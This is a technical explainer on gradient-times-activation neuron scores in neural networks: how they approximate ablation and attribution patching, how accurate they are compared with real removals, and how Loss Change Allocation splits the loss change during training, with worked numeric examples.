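# Gradient-times-activation scores per neuron as evidence of what a neural network is learning

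## What the score measures

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much one neuron in a neural network raises or lowers the network's error on a task. Researchers compute it for every neuron at once, rank the neurons by it, and sometimes add the scores into a total for the task. They use the scores to investigate which abilities a network is acquiring and in which neurons, because testing the network's answers can't settle this alone. Rising test results can show that a model has become better at grammar, but not where in the model the improvement occurred, or whether an ability that still fails the test has begun to form. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, used such scores to argue that a small language model was learning language but not physical reasoning or theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think and feel). How well the scores can support such a claim depends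 first on what they estimate.

### Neurons, loss and gradient

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that hand on a list of numbers for each token. Every layer contains a feed-forward block. The block multiplies the incoming list by one table of weights to get a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in it, and multiplies by a second table to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, and the value it takes on a given input is its activation, a. The block's output is then a plain sum:

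output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + a constant

Here v₁ is the fixed list of weights through which neuron 1 contributes to the rest of the network. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the interpretation of each activation as a coefficient on a stored vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual size of the longer list as four times the model's width. Pythia-410M, the model that Li and Li trained, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in all. Neurons are a natural unit for this accounting because each one supplies a separate term in the sum. If an experimenter sets one activation to zero, its term drops out and the rest of the block's output stays the same, although the change will affect later layers.

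The loss, L, is the training error. For next-token prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. A neuron's gradient, g, is the rate at which the loss changes as that neuron's activation changes, with the later layers recomputed. If g = −0.4, raising the activation by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.004.

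### From the gradient to the score

The direct way to find out what a neuron contributes is ablation: set it to zero, run the network again, and compare the losses. The score replaces this experiment with an extrapolation. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the neuron's actual activation, and zero lies at a distance a from there. If the loss ran in a straight line between the two points, it would change by slope times distance. Taylor's theorem makes the step exact by adding a remainder R:

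L(a = 0) = L(a) − g × a + R

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the formula in this form and wrote the remainder out as half of a² times the second derivative of the loss at some point between zero and a. The second derivative measures how much the line bends. They then dropped the term, mostly because computing it costs too much, and partly because ReLU, the non-linear function common in image networks at the time, tends to keep it small. Without the remainder the equation rearranges to

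g × a ≈ L(a) − L(a = 0)

which is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it. A negative score therefore means that the loss is lower with the neuron in place, so the neuron helps on this input. A positive score means that it hurts.

The score's sign and size both depend on the activation and the gradient. A neuron with a positive activation helps when the gradient is negative, because increasing the activation would lower the loss further. If the non-linear function allows negative activations, a neuron with a negative activation helps when the gradient is positive. A neuron scores zero on an input if either its activation or its gradient is zero there, however large the other is.

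Molchanov and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an image network they could delete. They cared more about the size of each part's effect than its direction, so they used the absolute value of g × a. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the same criterion to find the parts of an image network that drive a chosen feature. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) repeated the derivation for the feed-forward neurons of language models, again with the absolute value, and called the highest-scoring neurons task-specific. The absolute value is reasonable for finding neurons that matter to a task, but it removes the distinction between helping and hurting. That distinction is necessary for any argument that a network is getting better at something.

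The meaning of the score's sign also depends on which quantity is differentiated. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the probability of the right answer instead of the gradient of the loss. A positive score there marks a helpful neuron, because a higher probability of the right answer is better.

### Zero is only one possible reference

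The derivation works for any reference value. If a_alt is some other activation that the neuron might have had, then

g × (a − a_alt) ≈ L(a) − L(a_alt)

and the zero version is the special case a_alt = 0. The alternative value usually comes from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one relevant detail so that the correct continuation flips. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". They run both prompts, take each neuron's activation on the first minus its activation on the second, and multiply by a gradient. This is attribution patching, a cheap stand-in for activation patching, in which the experimenter actually copies the activation from one run into the other. Their metric is the difference between the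 model's raw scores for the two continuations, so positive again means helpful.

Papers differ in the order of subtraction. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) both put the alternative activation first, which gives the change that the swap would cause. The formula above gives the advantage of leaving the neuron alone, which has the same size but the opposite sign.

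Han and colleagues defend the swap by arguing that zero lies outside the range of values a neuron naturally takes, so a drop in performance after zeroing may have nothing to do with what the neuron does. That is a good reason to prefer swaps in an experiment, but the choice of reference also changes what the score measures. A neuron that supports every English sentence equally, and so has the same activation on "keys" and "key", scores exactly zero against the alternative prompt, though its score against zero may be large. The swap picks out neurons that distinguish the two prompts, while the comparison with zero includes everything a neuron contributes to the prediction, even what it would contribute to almost any prompt.

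### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. Its margin z is its raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. Here z = a₁ + a₂, the sum of two neurons' activations, each with an output weight of 1. On one input, a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0.1, so z = 0.3. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−z) = 0.574, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−z) = 0.554.

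The slope of this loss with respect to z is minus the probability of the wrong answer, −0.426. Both neurons feed the margin with weight 1, so both have this gradient. Their scores are

- neuron 1: −0.426 × 0.2 = −0.085
- neuron 2: −0.426 × 0.1 = −0.043

Ablation gives the true effects to compare with these scores. Without neuron 1 the margin falls to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.644, so the true effect is 0.554 − 0.644 = −0.090. Without neuron 2 the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.598 and the true effect is −0.044. The scores have the right sign and order but are slightly too small in magnitude, because they assume a constant slope and the loss curve gets steeper as the margin shrinks. The second-order term, the first one the scores omit, accounts for almost the whole gap. The second derivative here is 0.244, and half of 0.244 × 0.2² is 0.005, which is the difference between −0.085 and −0.090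 for neuron 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the same term for swaps, with the square of the activation difference in place of a². The term grows with the square of the change in activation, so halving the change cuts it to a quarter. In a real network the loss can curve much more than it does here, which makes the estimate correspondingly worse.

If an alternative prompt gives a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 0.1, neuron 1's swap score is −0.426 × 0.15 = −0.064, compared with a true effect of −0.067. Neuron 2's swap score is zero, although it accounts for a third of the margin on the original prompt.

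### From one neuron to a task

The score is appealing because it takes little compute. As Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, exact measurement needs a separate intervention for each of the N components on every prompt, whereas one backward pass estimates all N. Training already needs this backward pass. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, combining each layer's gradients with the connecting weights to get the gradients one layer down. This produces the gradient of every activation as an intermediate result. In the example above, the backward pass computes the slope −0.426 once, and both neurons' scores use it. The only remaining step is to multiply each gradient by its activation, which the forward run has already produced.

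The zero version needs only one forward run and one backward pass. Swaps need a second forward run to collect the alternative activations. Exhaustive patching would instead take a forward run for each neuron activation. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, where a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion activations if each neuron is counted separately at each token.

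A single input provides little information about a task, so researchers combine scores over many examples. Onami and colleagues take the mean, while Han and colleagues take the sum. The sum ranks the neurons within a task in the same order as the mean, but it grows with the number of examples. Han and colleagues' smallest language task has 304 minimal pairs and their largest has 2,664, so differences in raw sums between tasks would largely reflect dataset size. They compare only which neurons score highest in each task.

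Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged. A neuron that scores −0.2 on half the examples and +0.2 on the other half has a mean of zero, the same as a neuron that scores zero on every example. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging to avoid this. The signed mean is better for estimating a neuron's net effect on the task's loss, even when it is zero.

A neuron has an activation, and therefore a score, at every token, so the result also depends on which tokens are included. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sums the scores over all positions. Han and colleagues use only the last token before the answer, which leaves out whatever a neuron did earlier in the sentence, such as when the model read the word "keys".

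Adding the averaged scores of all neurons gives a total for the task, and adding or averaging the totals of several tasks gives a figure for a domain such as language or physical reasoning. The list of neuron scores, or its total, is called the first-order loss decomposition, but the scores do not add up to the loss. In the example, the scores total −0.128, while the loss is 0.554. Removing both neurons reduces the margin to zero and raises the loss to 0.693, so their joint effect is −0.139, while their separate effects add up to −0.134. The extra 0.005 arises because removing one neuron makes the loss more sensitive to the other.

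Molchanov and colleagues assume in their derivation that the network's parts are independent, and concede that in reality they are not. They argue that ordinary training relies on the same assumption at every gradient step. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a training step changes each weight only slightly, while an ablation sets an activation to zero.

The total is even harder to interpret in a deep network. Suppose one neuron with activation 0.3 feeds a single neuron in the next layer, which copies the value and passes it on as the margin. Each neuron's gradient includes the whole route to the loss, so each scores −0.128 and the total is −0.255. Yet removing either neuron, or both, raises the loss by only 0.139. A total over a network of 24 layers counts such shared contributions repeatedly, and adding a layer that only passes signals along can make the total larger in magnitude.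 The total therefore has no direct interpretation as an amount of loss, but it is still a usable index for comparing like with like, such as the same network on the same task at two moments.

### Three changes in the loss

Papers in this area write ΔL, "change in loss", for the effect of removing a neuron from a trained network, of replacing its activation with the value from another prompt, or of training the network for one more step. The score g × a estimates the effect of removal, and the version with an alternative activation estimates the effect of replacement. Neither estimates the effect of a training step.

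For the training step a separate first-order formula exists. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, multiply the gradient of each weight by the distance the weight has just moved:

change in loss from one weight ≈ (gradient of the weight) × (new value − old value)

The sum of these products over all the weights approximates the actual change in the training loss from one step to the next. A negative product means that the weight's movement helped reduce the loss. Lan and colleagues call this method Loss Change Allocation.

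The two-neuron network shows how much the quantities differ. The gradient for neuron 1's output weight is −0.426 × 0.2 = −0.085. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight from 1 to 1.0085.

| Change to the network | First-order formula | Result for neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: activation 0.2 becomes 0 | g × a | −0.085 |
| Replacement: activation 0.2 becomes 0.05 | g × (a − a_alt) | −0.064 |
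| Training step: output weight 1 becomes 1.0085 | weight gradient × weight movement | −0.0007 |

The first two rows give the current loss minus the loss after the intervention, and the third gives the loss after the step minus the loss before it. Setting the learning rate to zero makes the third result zero but doesn't change the other two, so a frozen network still has a score for every neuron even though it is learning nothing.

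The weight gradient equals the removal score in this example because the two are related algebraically. A neuron affects later layers only through its output weights, so g × a, summed over a prompt's tokens, equals the sum of each output weight times its gradient. The score therefore multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's entire distance from zero, whereas the allocation for that weight multiplies the gradient by the distance the weight moved in the latest step. Most of the distance from zero may have nothing to do with learning, because networks start training with random nonzero weights and so have scores before the first update.

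A neuron's score can become more negative between two points in training without the network getting better at its task. The score approximates the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, so it can become more negative either because the network's loss has fallen or because the loss without the neuron has risen. Only a fall in the network's loss is an improvement at the task. The loss without the neuron rises when the network comes to depend on that neuron for something other parts used to supply, and this can happen while the network's loss stays the same.

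## Checking the score against real removals and swaps

An experimenter can test the score g × a by removing the neuron and measuring how the loss changes. Engineers who wanted to shrink image networks ran this test first, and interpretability researchers later ran a similar test by swapping activations in language models. Both groups found that the score ranks individual units by their effect in roughly the right order. There is less evidence that it accurately estimates the size of each effect, and a sum over many neurons can be badly wrong even when each estimate is close.

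### Removing channels from image networks

The idea dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky proposed skeletonization, a method for trimming unneeded units from a network. As *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes it, they multiplied each unit's output by a gate z, set to 1, and took the average negative gradient of the loss with respect to z as the unit's importance. Setting z to 0 removes the unit. The gate outputs z × a, so by the chain rule its gradient at z = 1 is g × a. Skeletonization therefore used the same score with the sign reversed.

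In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun and colleagues treated the first-order term as zero, because gradients average out to about zero over the training data after enough training, and used second derivatives instead. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term and averaged its absolute value, so that large positive and negative values on individual examples could not cancel. If the values follow a bell curve around zero, this average is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a unit. The correlations that Molchanov and colleagues reported therefore test the size of the score but not its sign.

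The units in these tests are feature maps, which are larger than single neurons. A feature map is the grid of activations an image network produces by applying one filter at every position in the picture. Molchanov and colleagues took VGG-16, which has 4,224 feature maps, and trained it further to recognize 200 species of birds. They then set each map to zero in turn and recorded the absolute change in loss. They ranked the maps by this change and again by the score, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same for a second network, AlexNet, and for two other image collections.

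| Network and images | Within each layer | All layers, raw score | All layers, rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Within a layer, the score tracks the real effects fairly well, though for VGG-16 on birds the correlation varies from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Across layers, the raw score is nearly useless for VGG-16, because its typical size changes with depth in a way that the real effects do not. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer fixes most of this problem. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which AlexNet was first trained, the score did no better within layers than the size of the filter's weights, which had a correlation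 of 0.57.

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues moved the measurement to gates placed after batch normalization, a step that subtracts a channel's average over a batch of images and divides by its spread. They again set filters to zero one at a time, on a few thousand ImageNet images, but now took the squared change in loss as the true importance. The scores matched true importance much better than before. The Spearman correlation was 0.965 across the layers of the roughly 100-layer ResNet-101, 0.932 for DenseNet-201, and 0.999 for an 11-layer version of VGG. The Pearson correlation, which also depends on the relative sizes of the effects, was 0.925, 0.967, and 0.798, respectively. The 2016 score, computed on layer outputs, had Spearman correlations of only 0.287 on ResNet-101 and 0.472 on DenseNet-201, but 0.968 on VGG.

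Much of this difference comes from where the gradient is taken. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when Molchanov and colleagues put the gate before batch normalization instead of after it. This is probably because batch normalization cancels small changes of scale. Shrinking a channel by 1 percent also shrinks its spread by 1 percent, so the normalized output barely changes and the gate's gradient is close to zero. But setting the channel to zero removes its signal. Transformers also normalize, but they divide all of a token's numbers by a common factor, which one neuron usually affects very little.

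These tests measure effects on a network without further training. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* alternates removal with further training, during which other units may take over the work of those removed. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compares the first-order score of the pruned parameters with the network's performance after pruning and further training. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair, was 0.046 with final accuracy (p = 0.39) and −0.009 with final loss (p = 0.86), neither distinguishable from zero. The paper presents the signs of these correlations as evidence against the score and in favor of pruning by weight size, but the correlations for weight size are just as close to zero. The safer interpretation is that a unit's current importance is a poor predictor of how well the network could learn to do without it.

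### Attribution patching in language models

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed the swap version of the score as a linear approximation to activation patching in language models. Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, then ran what they describe as the first systematic study of its accuracy. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. In their main test for neurons, the model has to name the country a city is in. The city is Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the alternative. They copied activations from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and measured how much the loss on "Spain" changed.

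Kramár and colleagues counted the forward runs needed to find the ten, hundred or thousand units with the largest true effects when an experimenter checks units by real patching in order of their estimated effect. With a perfect ordering, finding the top hundred takes a hundred checks. A large estimate for a unit with a small true effect adds only one unnecessary check, but a tiny estimate for a unit with a large true effect is a serious problem because the experimenter may never reach that unit. The researchers traced such misses to two causes.

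**Saturated attention.** Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query and a key, and the model compares each query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns the match values into weights that sum to one. When one match value is far above the rest, its weight is close to one, and small changes in the match values barely change that weight.

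Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first token's match value exceeds the second's by 6. The first token's attention weight is then 1/(1 + e^−6) = 0.998, and the slope of the weight is 0.0025. If a swap changes the difference from 6 to −2, the linear estimate of the drop in weight is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The weight actually falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The estimate is about 45 times too small, so the unit disappears from the top of the ranking.

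Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and linearizing only what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the alternative prompt with the keys from the original one, calculate the new attention weights, and multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to them. They do the equivalent for keys. The fix takes less compute than two forward passes, and it removed many of the misses among queries and keys. But it corrects only the estimates for queries and keys. A feed-forward neuron that affects the loss through saturated attention in a later layer still gets a gradient that has passed through the flat part of the softmax.

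The linear approximation can badly misestimate a neuron's total effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A neuron affects the output directly through the sum that runs from its layer to the end of the network, and indirectly by changing what later layers do. Suppose a swap has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a true total of +0.05. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by just 5 percent, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

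Kramár and colleagues break such cancellations with a method they call GradDrop. For each layer, they block the gradient that flows through it and recompute the estimate, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. They then average the absolute values of all the estimates. In this example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate to about 1.00, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant after averaging. The result can flag neurons worth checking, but it no longer estimates the signed change in loss because the method blocks some paths and takes absolute values.

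The repair noticeably improved the worst misses among neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model. For two of the three neurons that Kramár and colleagues highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation caused the misses. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. After the repairs, only a small minority of the important units were still missed. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on a carefully matched pair of prompts.

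The most relevant result for task scores comes from a set of prompts that call for either "a" or "an". Averaging the estimates over many prompts makes cancellation matter less, because cancellation depends on the details of each prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend attribution patching without either repair for neurons on sets of prompts. They also recommend measuring a neuron's value after the non-linear function rather than before, because the loss is closer to linear in that value.

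All of this evidence is about how the score ranks units. Kramár and colleagues say they did not test how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones, and they did not count units whose effects were overestimated. Their experiments use swaps, and they expect the results to carry over to zeroing but call this speculation.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared the sizes of estimated and true effects, mostly for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error of the estimate as a percentage of the range of true effects. Plain attribution patching had errors from 7 percent, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model completing a later year, to 69 percent, for Pythia-410M recalling facts. The estimates were not especially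 accurate for Pythia-410M, the architecture that Li and Li trained. Its other errors were 22 percent on a task that asks who received an object and 36 percent on the year task. Kendall's correlation between estimated and true rankings was as low as 0.35 for this model, meaning that about two in three pairs of components were in the right order.

Zhang and Wang also looked for the source of the error. Most of the curvature in the network's response comes from the layers after the neuron, rather than from the neuron's own non-linear function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the function's curvature alone produced errors above 750 percent, worse than making no correction.

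Zhang and Wang's results offer some reassurance about feed-forward neurons. Adding the second-order term for the whole network cut the error by 56 to 67 percent when they measured neurons before the non-linear function, but by only 2 to 7 percent when they measured them after it, as g × a does. They take the smaller reduction as a sign that the response to the neuron's output is nearly linear. That is plausible, but the error could also come from higher-order terms, so the result does not show that the error was small to begin with.

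**Integrated gradients** account for curvature by averaging the gradients at several points between the activation's actual value and the reference value, then multiplying that average by the distance between the two values. For neuron 1 in the earlier two-neuron example, the slope is −0.426 at the actual activation of 0.2 and −0.475 at zero. These average to −0.450, and −0.450 × 0.2 = −0.090, which matches the true effect. In the saturated attention example, the method would include the steep middle of the curve, which the slope at the starting point misses.

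Integrated gradients with ten points reduced the error on the object task from 18 to 3 percent in GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI. The gains in Pythia-410M were modest, with the error falling from 22 to 17 percent on the object task, 36 to 25 percent on the year task and 69 to 64 percent on factual recall. For a smooth function, the method should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. An error of 64 percent at ten points is therefore hard to attribute to ordinary curvature, so the factual recall figures warrant some caution. The method also takes a lot of computation because each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of computing per task on one graphics processor for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

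A method can also do well on one test and badly on another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, includes tests of faithfulness, or how well a selected subnetwork reproduces the full model's behavior. GIM is a modified gradient method aimed at such tests, which score connections between components. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effect of each attention head on 12 of 13 tasks. The same distinction between selecting connections and estimating effects applies to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where attribution patching beat earlier methods at selection. A good selection needs the important connections near the top of the list, but their scores can be very inaccurate.

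**Relevance-based gradients** change the backward pass. They come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use a version they call a robustified gradient, which has special rules for three kinds of operation.

For a non-linear function f, the identity rule replaces the slope at x with the ratio f(x)/x, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to (x, f(x)). If f(0) = 0, this ratio times x is exactly how much f drops when x is set to zero. For example, SiLU, an activation function common in recent models, has a value of 1.76 and a slope of 1.09 at x = 2. The slope times x predicts a drop of 2.18, while the ratio, 0.88, times x gives the correct drop of 1.76.

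When two numbers that both depend on the input are multiplied, the half rule passes half of the usual gradient back to each. Suppose an earlier neuron with activation a feeds both factors, so that the product is a². Removing the neuron changes the product by a², but the ordinary gradient is 2a, so gradient times activation gives 2a². The half rule reduces this to the correct value, a². Such products occur in attention and in the gated feed-forward blocks of many current models. The third rule treats the divisor in a normalization step as a constant.

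Jafari and colleagues tested the approach on language models in *RelP* (2025). According to Ernst and colleagues, the modified gradients estimated patching effects better than raw gradients did. Ernst and colleagues' own experiment shows that errors remain. On an English-to-French translation task in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they intervened on a random selection of the 16 units with the largest predicted benefit under the robustified gradient. Intervening on some of these units lowered the model's raw score for the right answer, so the prediction had the wrong sign even near the top of the ranking. The best strength of intervention also differed from unit to unit. The units were individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons, and the intervention moved them toward their values on prompts with worked examples. The result is therefore a reason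 for caution about first-order estimates in general, but it does not measure the error rate of g × a.

### How far the response stays straight

A first-order score is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly over the distance in question. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested this for feed-forward neurons in seven models, from BERT to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They shifted the activation of each randomly chosen neuron by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. They counted a neuron as linear if shift and probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and +2.

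By this standard, 92 to 97 percent of neurons were linear in six of the seven models, including 96.6 percent in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, with 65.5 percent. Correlations fell as the range widened toward ±10, which covers most naturally occurring activations, but they stayed high. Larger models had higher correlations, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to each neuron having less influence.

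A correlation of 0.95 still allows large errors in the estimate. If the response to a shift x is x + 0.3x², the correlation over this range is 0.95. For a shift of −2, the slope at zero predicts a change of −2, but the true change is −0.8, so a neuron can pass the test with an estimate two and a half times too large. Removal also shifts a neuron by its own activation, which for some neurons is more than 2. The finding supports the view that single neurons usually behave simply, but it doesn't put a tight limit on the error of g × a.

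Zhao and colleagues also compared the ordinary gradient with the slope of the line they had fitted to the measured changes. The sizes agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.961, but the signs did not, and the average fell to −0.429 when signs were included. To correct this, they multiplied the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.81. Integrated gradients reached 0.54 and took more than a hundred times as long.

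An argument about helping and hurting depends on the sign, but the sign problem concerns the bare gradient and is not evidence against the score. The corrected estimate, g times the sign of a, always has the same sign as g × a. The problem is still mathematically odd, because if the output responds linearly to an added shift, the slope must equal the gradient, including its sign. The most natural explanation is that the measured slope effectively counts movement away from zero as positive, which reverses the direction for a neuron with a negative activation. This would also explain why the raw gradient had correlations of about −0.9 in the BERT models, whose activation function turns a wide range of inputs into small negative outputs.

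### Why good estimates can add up to a bad total

Suppose that 60 neurons each add 0.05 to the margin between the right and the wrong answer. The margin is 3, the probability of the right answer is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.0474, so each neuron scores −0.00237. Removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.00243, so each score's magnitude is within 3 percent of the actual change.

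The 60 scores add up to −0.142, but removing all 60 neurons brings the margin to zero and raises the loss to 0.693. Their joint effect is therefore −0.645, more than four times the sum. Better estimates for the individual neurons would not help, because the exact effects of removing each neuron separately add up to only −0.146. The network can do without any one neuron as long as the other 59 remain. The sum can also overstate the joint effect, as it did for the two neurons in a chain in the previous section. Without knowing how the neurons interact, one cannot tell whether a sum overstates or understates their joint effect.

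These interactions appear in the Taylor expansion as one term for each pair of neurons. Each term is the product of the two activations and the rate at which one neuron's gradient changes with the other's activation. Pythia-410M has about 4.8 billion such pairs, so even if each term is negligible, their total may not be. Zhang and Wang leave the pair terms out of their correction because the number of extra computations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components. They note that this doesn't harm a ranking of single components but does affect the total for a group.

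Experiments confirm that the problem grows with the number of units. Zhao and colleagues shifted random sets of 1 to 4,096 neurons, each by up to 0.5, and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change they had predicted from the individual slopes. The correlation fell as the sets grew, though it stayed at 0.7 or above even for 4,096 neurons, and larger shifts reduced it further. This is better than the example might suggest, but the shifts were small, and 4,096 neurons make up only one layer of Pythia-410M. A total for the model covers 24 layers and estimates the effect of setting every activation to zero. The correlation would also remain high if all the predictions were too small by the same factor.

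Pruning gives similar evidence. In a very small image network, choosing first-layer filters to remove one at a time worked about as well as trying every combination, provided that only a few were removed. In large networks, the order of importance shifts as units are removed. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2019 that removing 10,000 units from ResNet-101 in one step and then retraining gave an error rate 0.68 percentage points higher than removing units in small batches and recomputing the scores each time. In their 2016 experiments, deleting feature maps in order of their signed effect on the loss led to lower accuracy than deleting those with the smallest absolute effect, even though removing some maps on their own lowered the loss. Molchanov and colleagues concluded that the large individual changes built up into instability.

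Signed sums can also mislead because positive and negative terms cancel. In the 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues could score a group of weights either by adding up gradient times weight and squaring the total, or by squaring each product before adding. When the group was too large, the signed sum had a very low correlation with the group's true importance, which they attributed to average gradients approaching zero once training has converged. Signed totals for a task could similarly cancel almost completely if they cover text like the training data and the network works well.

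Backup components cause a different kind of error, because they become active only after another component fails. Suppose neuron A adds its activation of 1 to the margin. A later neuron B also adds its output to the margin, and that output is 0.8 minus A's activation when the difference is positive and zero otherwise. With A present, B outputs zero and the margin is 1. Removing A activates B, so the margin falls only to 0.8 and the loss rises by 0.058. A's score is −0.269, nearly five times the size of this effect, because a small change in A's activation would not activate B. B's own score is zero because its activation is zero. Removing both neurons raises the loss by 0.380, more than the two scores or the two single removals would suggest.

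If the backup responds gradually instead of switching on at a threshold, the gradient already includes its response. A's score is then small, and actually removing A also has little effect, even though A may be supplying most of the signal. Kramár and colleagues discuss this as a limit of activation patching itself, which measures only a small effect for a component when later components make up for its loss. They cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, on self-repair in language models. GradDrop may partly correct for this, because one of its estimates blocks the layer where the later components compensate.

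An experimenter can avoid the summing problem for a chosen set of neurons by setting them all to zero and running the network once per prompt. This takes no more compute than removing a single neuron, and the measured effect includes every interaction and backup within the set, so it can replace the sum of scores. This method can't check a total over all the neurons in a network. A model with all its feed-forward neurons set to zero has lost most of its ability to process language, so we would learn little about a particular task from the model's loss on it.

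## Loss Change Allocation: splitting what training itself changes

Removing or swapping a neuron shows what a network with fixed weights depends on. Measuring what the network is learning requires tracking its weights as they change. Lan and colleagues do this with Loss Change Allocation (LCA). They multiply each weight's gradient by the weight's change in a training step, and count the product as that weight's share of the change in loss.

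### From the training path to the shares

Training takes a network from its starting weights to its final weights along some path. Over a very short stretch of that path, the loss changes by gradient times movement, summed over all the weights. Adding up the stretches gives a path integral:

L(end) − L(start) = ∫ (gradient of weight 1 × movement of weight 1 + gradient of weight 2 × movement of weight 2 + …)

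This is the fundamental theorem of calculus for many variables, and it is exact. The integral contains one term per weight, so integrating each term separately gives that weight's share of the change in loss, and the shares add up to the whole change. Each share is in the same units as the loss, and is negative if the weight's changes lowered the loss and positive if they raised it.

The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, produces the movements using mini-batches, which are small samples of the training data. But Lan and colleagues take the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, because a movement that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the rest of the data.

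The total change in loss depends only on where the path starts and ends, but how it is split among the weights depends on the route. Suppose the loss is 1 − w₁w₂ and both weights go from 0 to 1. If they move together, each gets a share of −0.5. If w₁ moves first, the loss stays at 1 while w₂ is zero, so w₁ gets zero and w₂ gets the entire −1, even though neither weight could have lowered the loss alone. LCA follows the route the optimizer took. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026), which applies the same integral to image restoration models, uses the straight line between a baseline model and a target model. This requires no record of training and gives the correct total, but in the example above it would credit both weights equally, whichever moved first.

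### Why the simple product overstates learning

The integral requires the gradient at every point on the path. The first-order version uses only the gradient at the start of each step and assumes it stays constant until the end. For example, if a single weight w has loss w²/2, the gradient is w. For a large step from 1 to −0.9, past the minimum at 0, the first-order estimate of the loss change is 1 × (−1.9) = −1.9. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0.405, a change of −0.095, so the estimate is 20 times too large.

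Simpson's rule corrects this by averaging the gradient over the step:

average gradient = (gradient at start + 4 × gradient at midpoint + gradient at end) / 6

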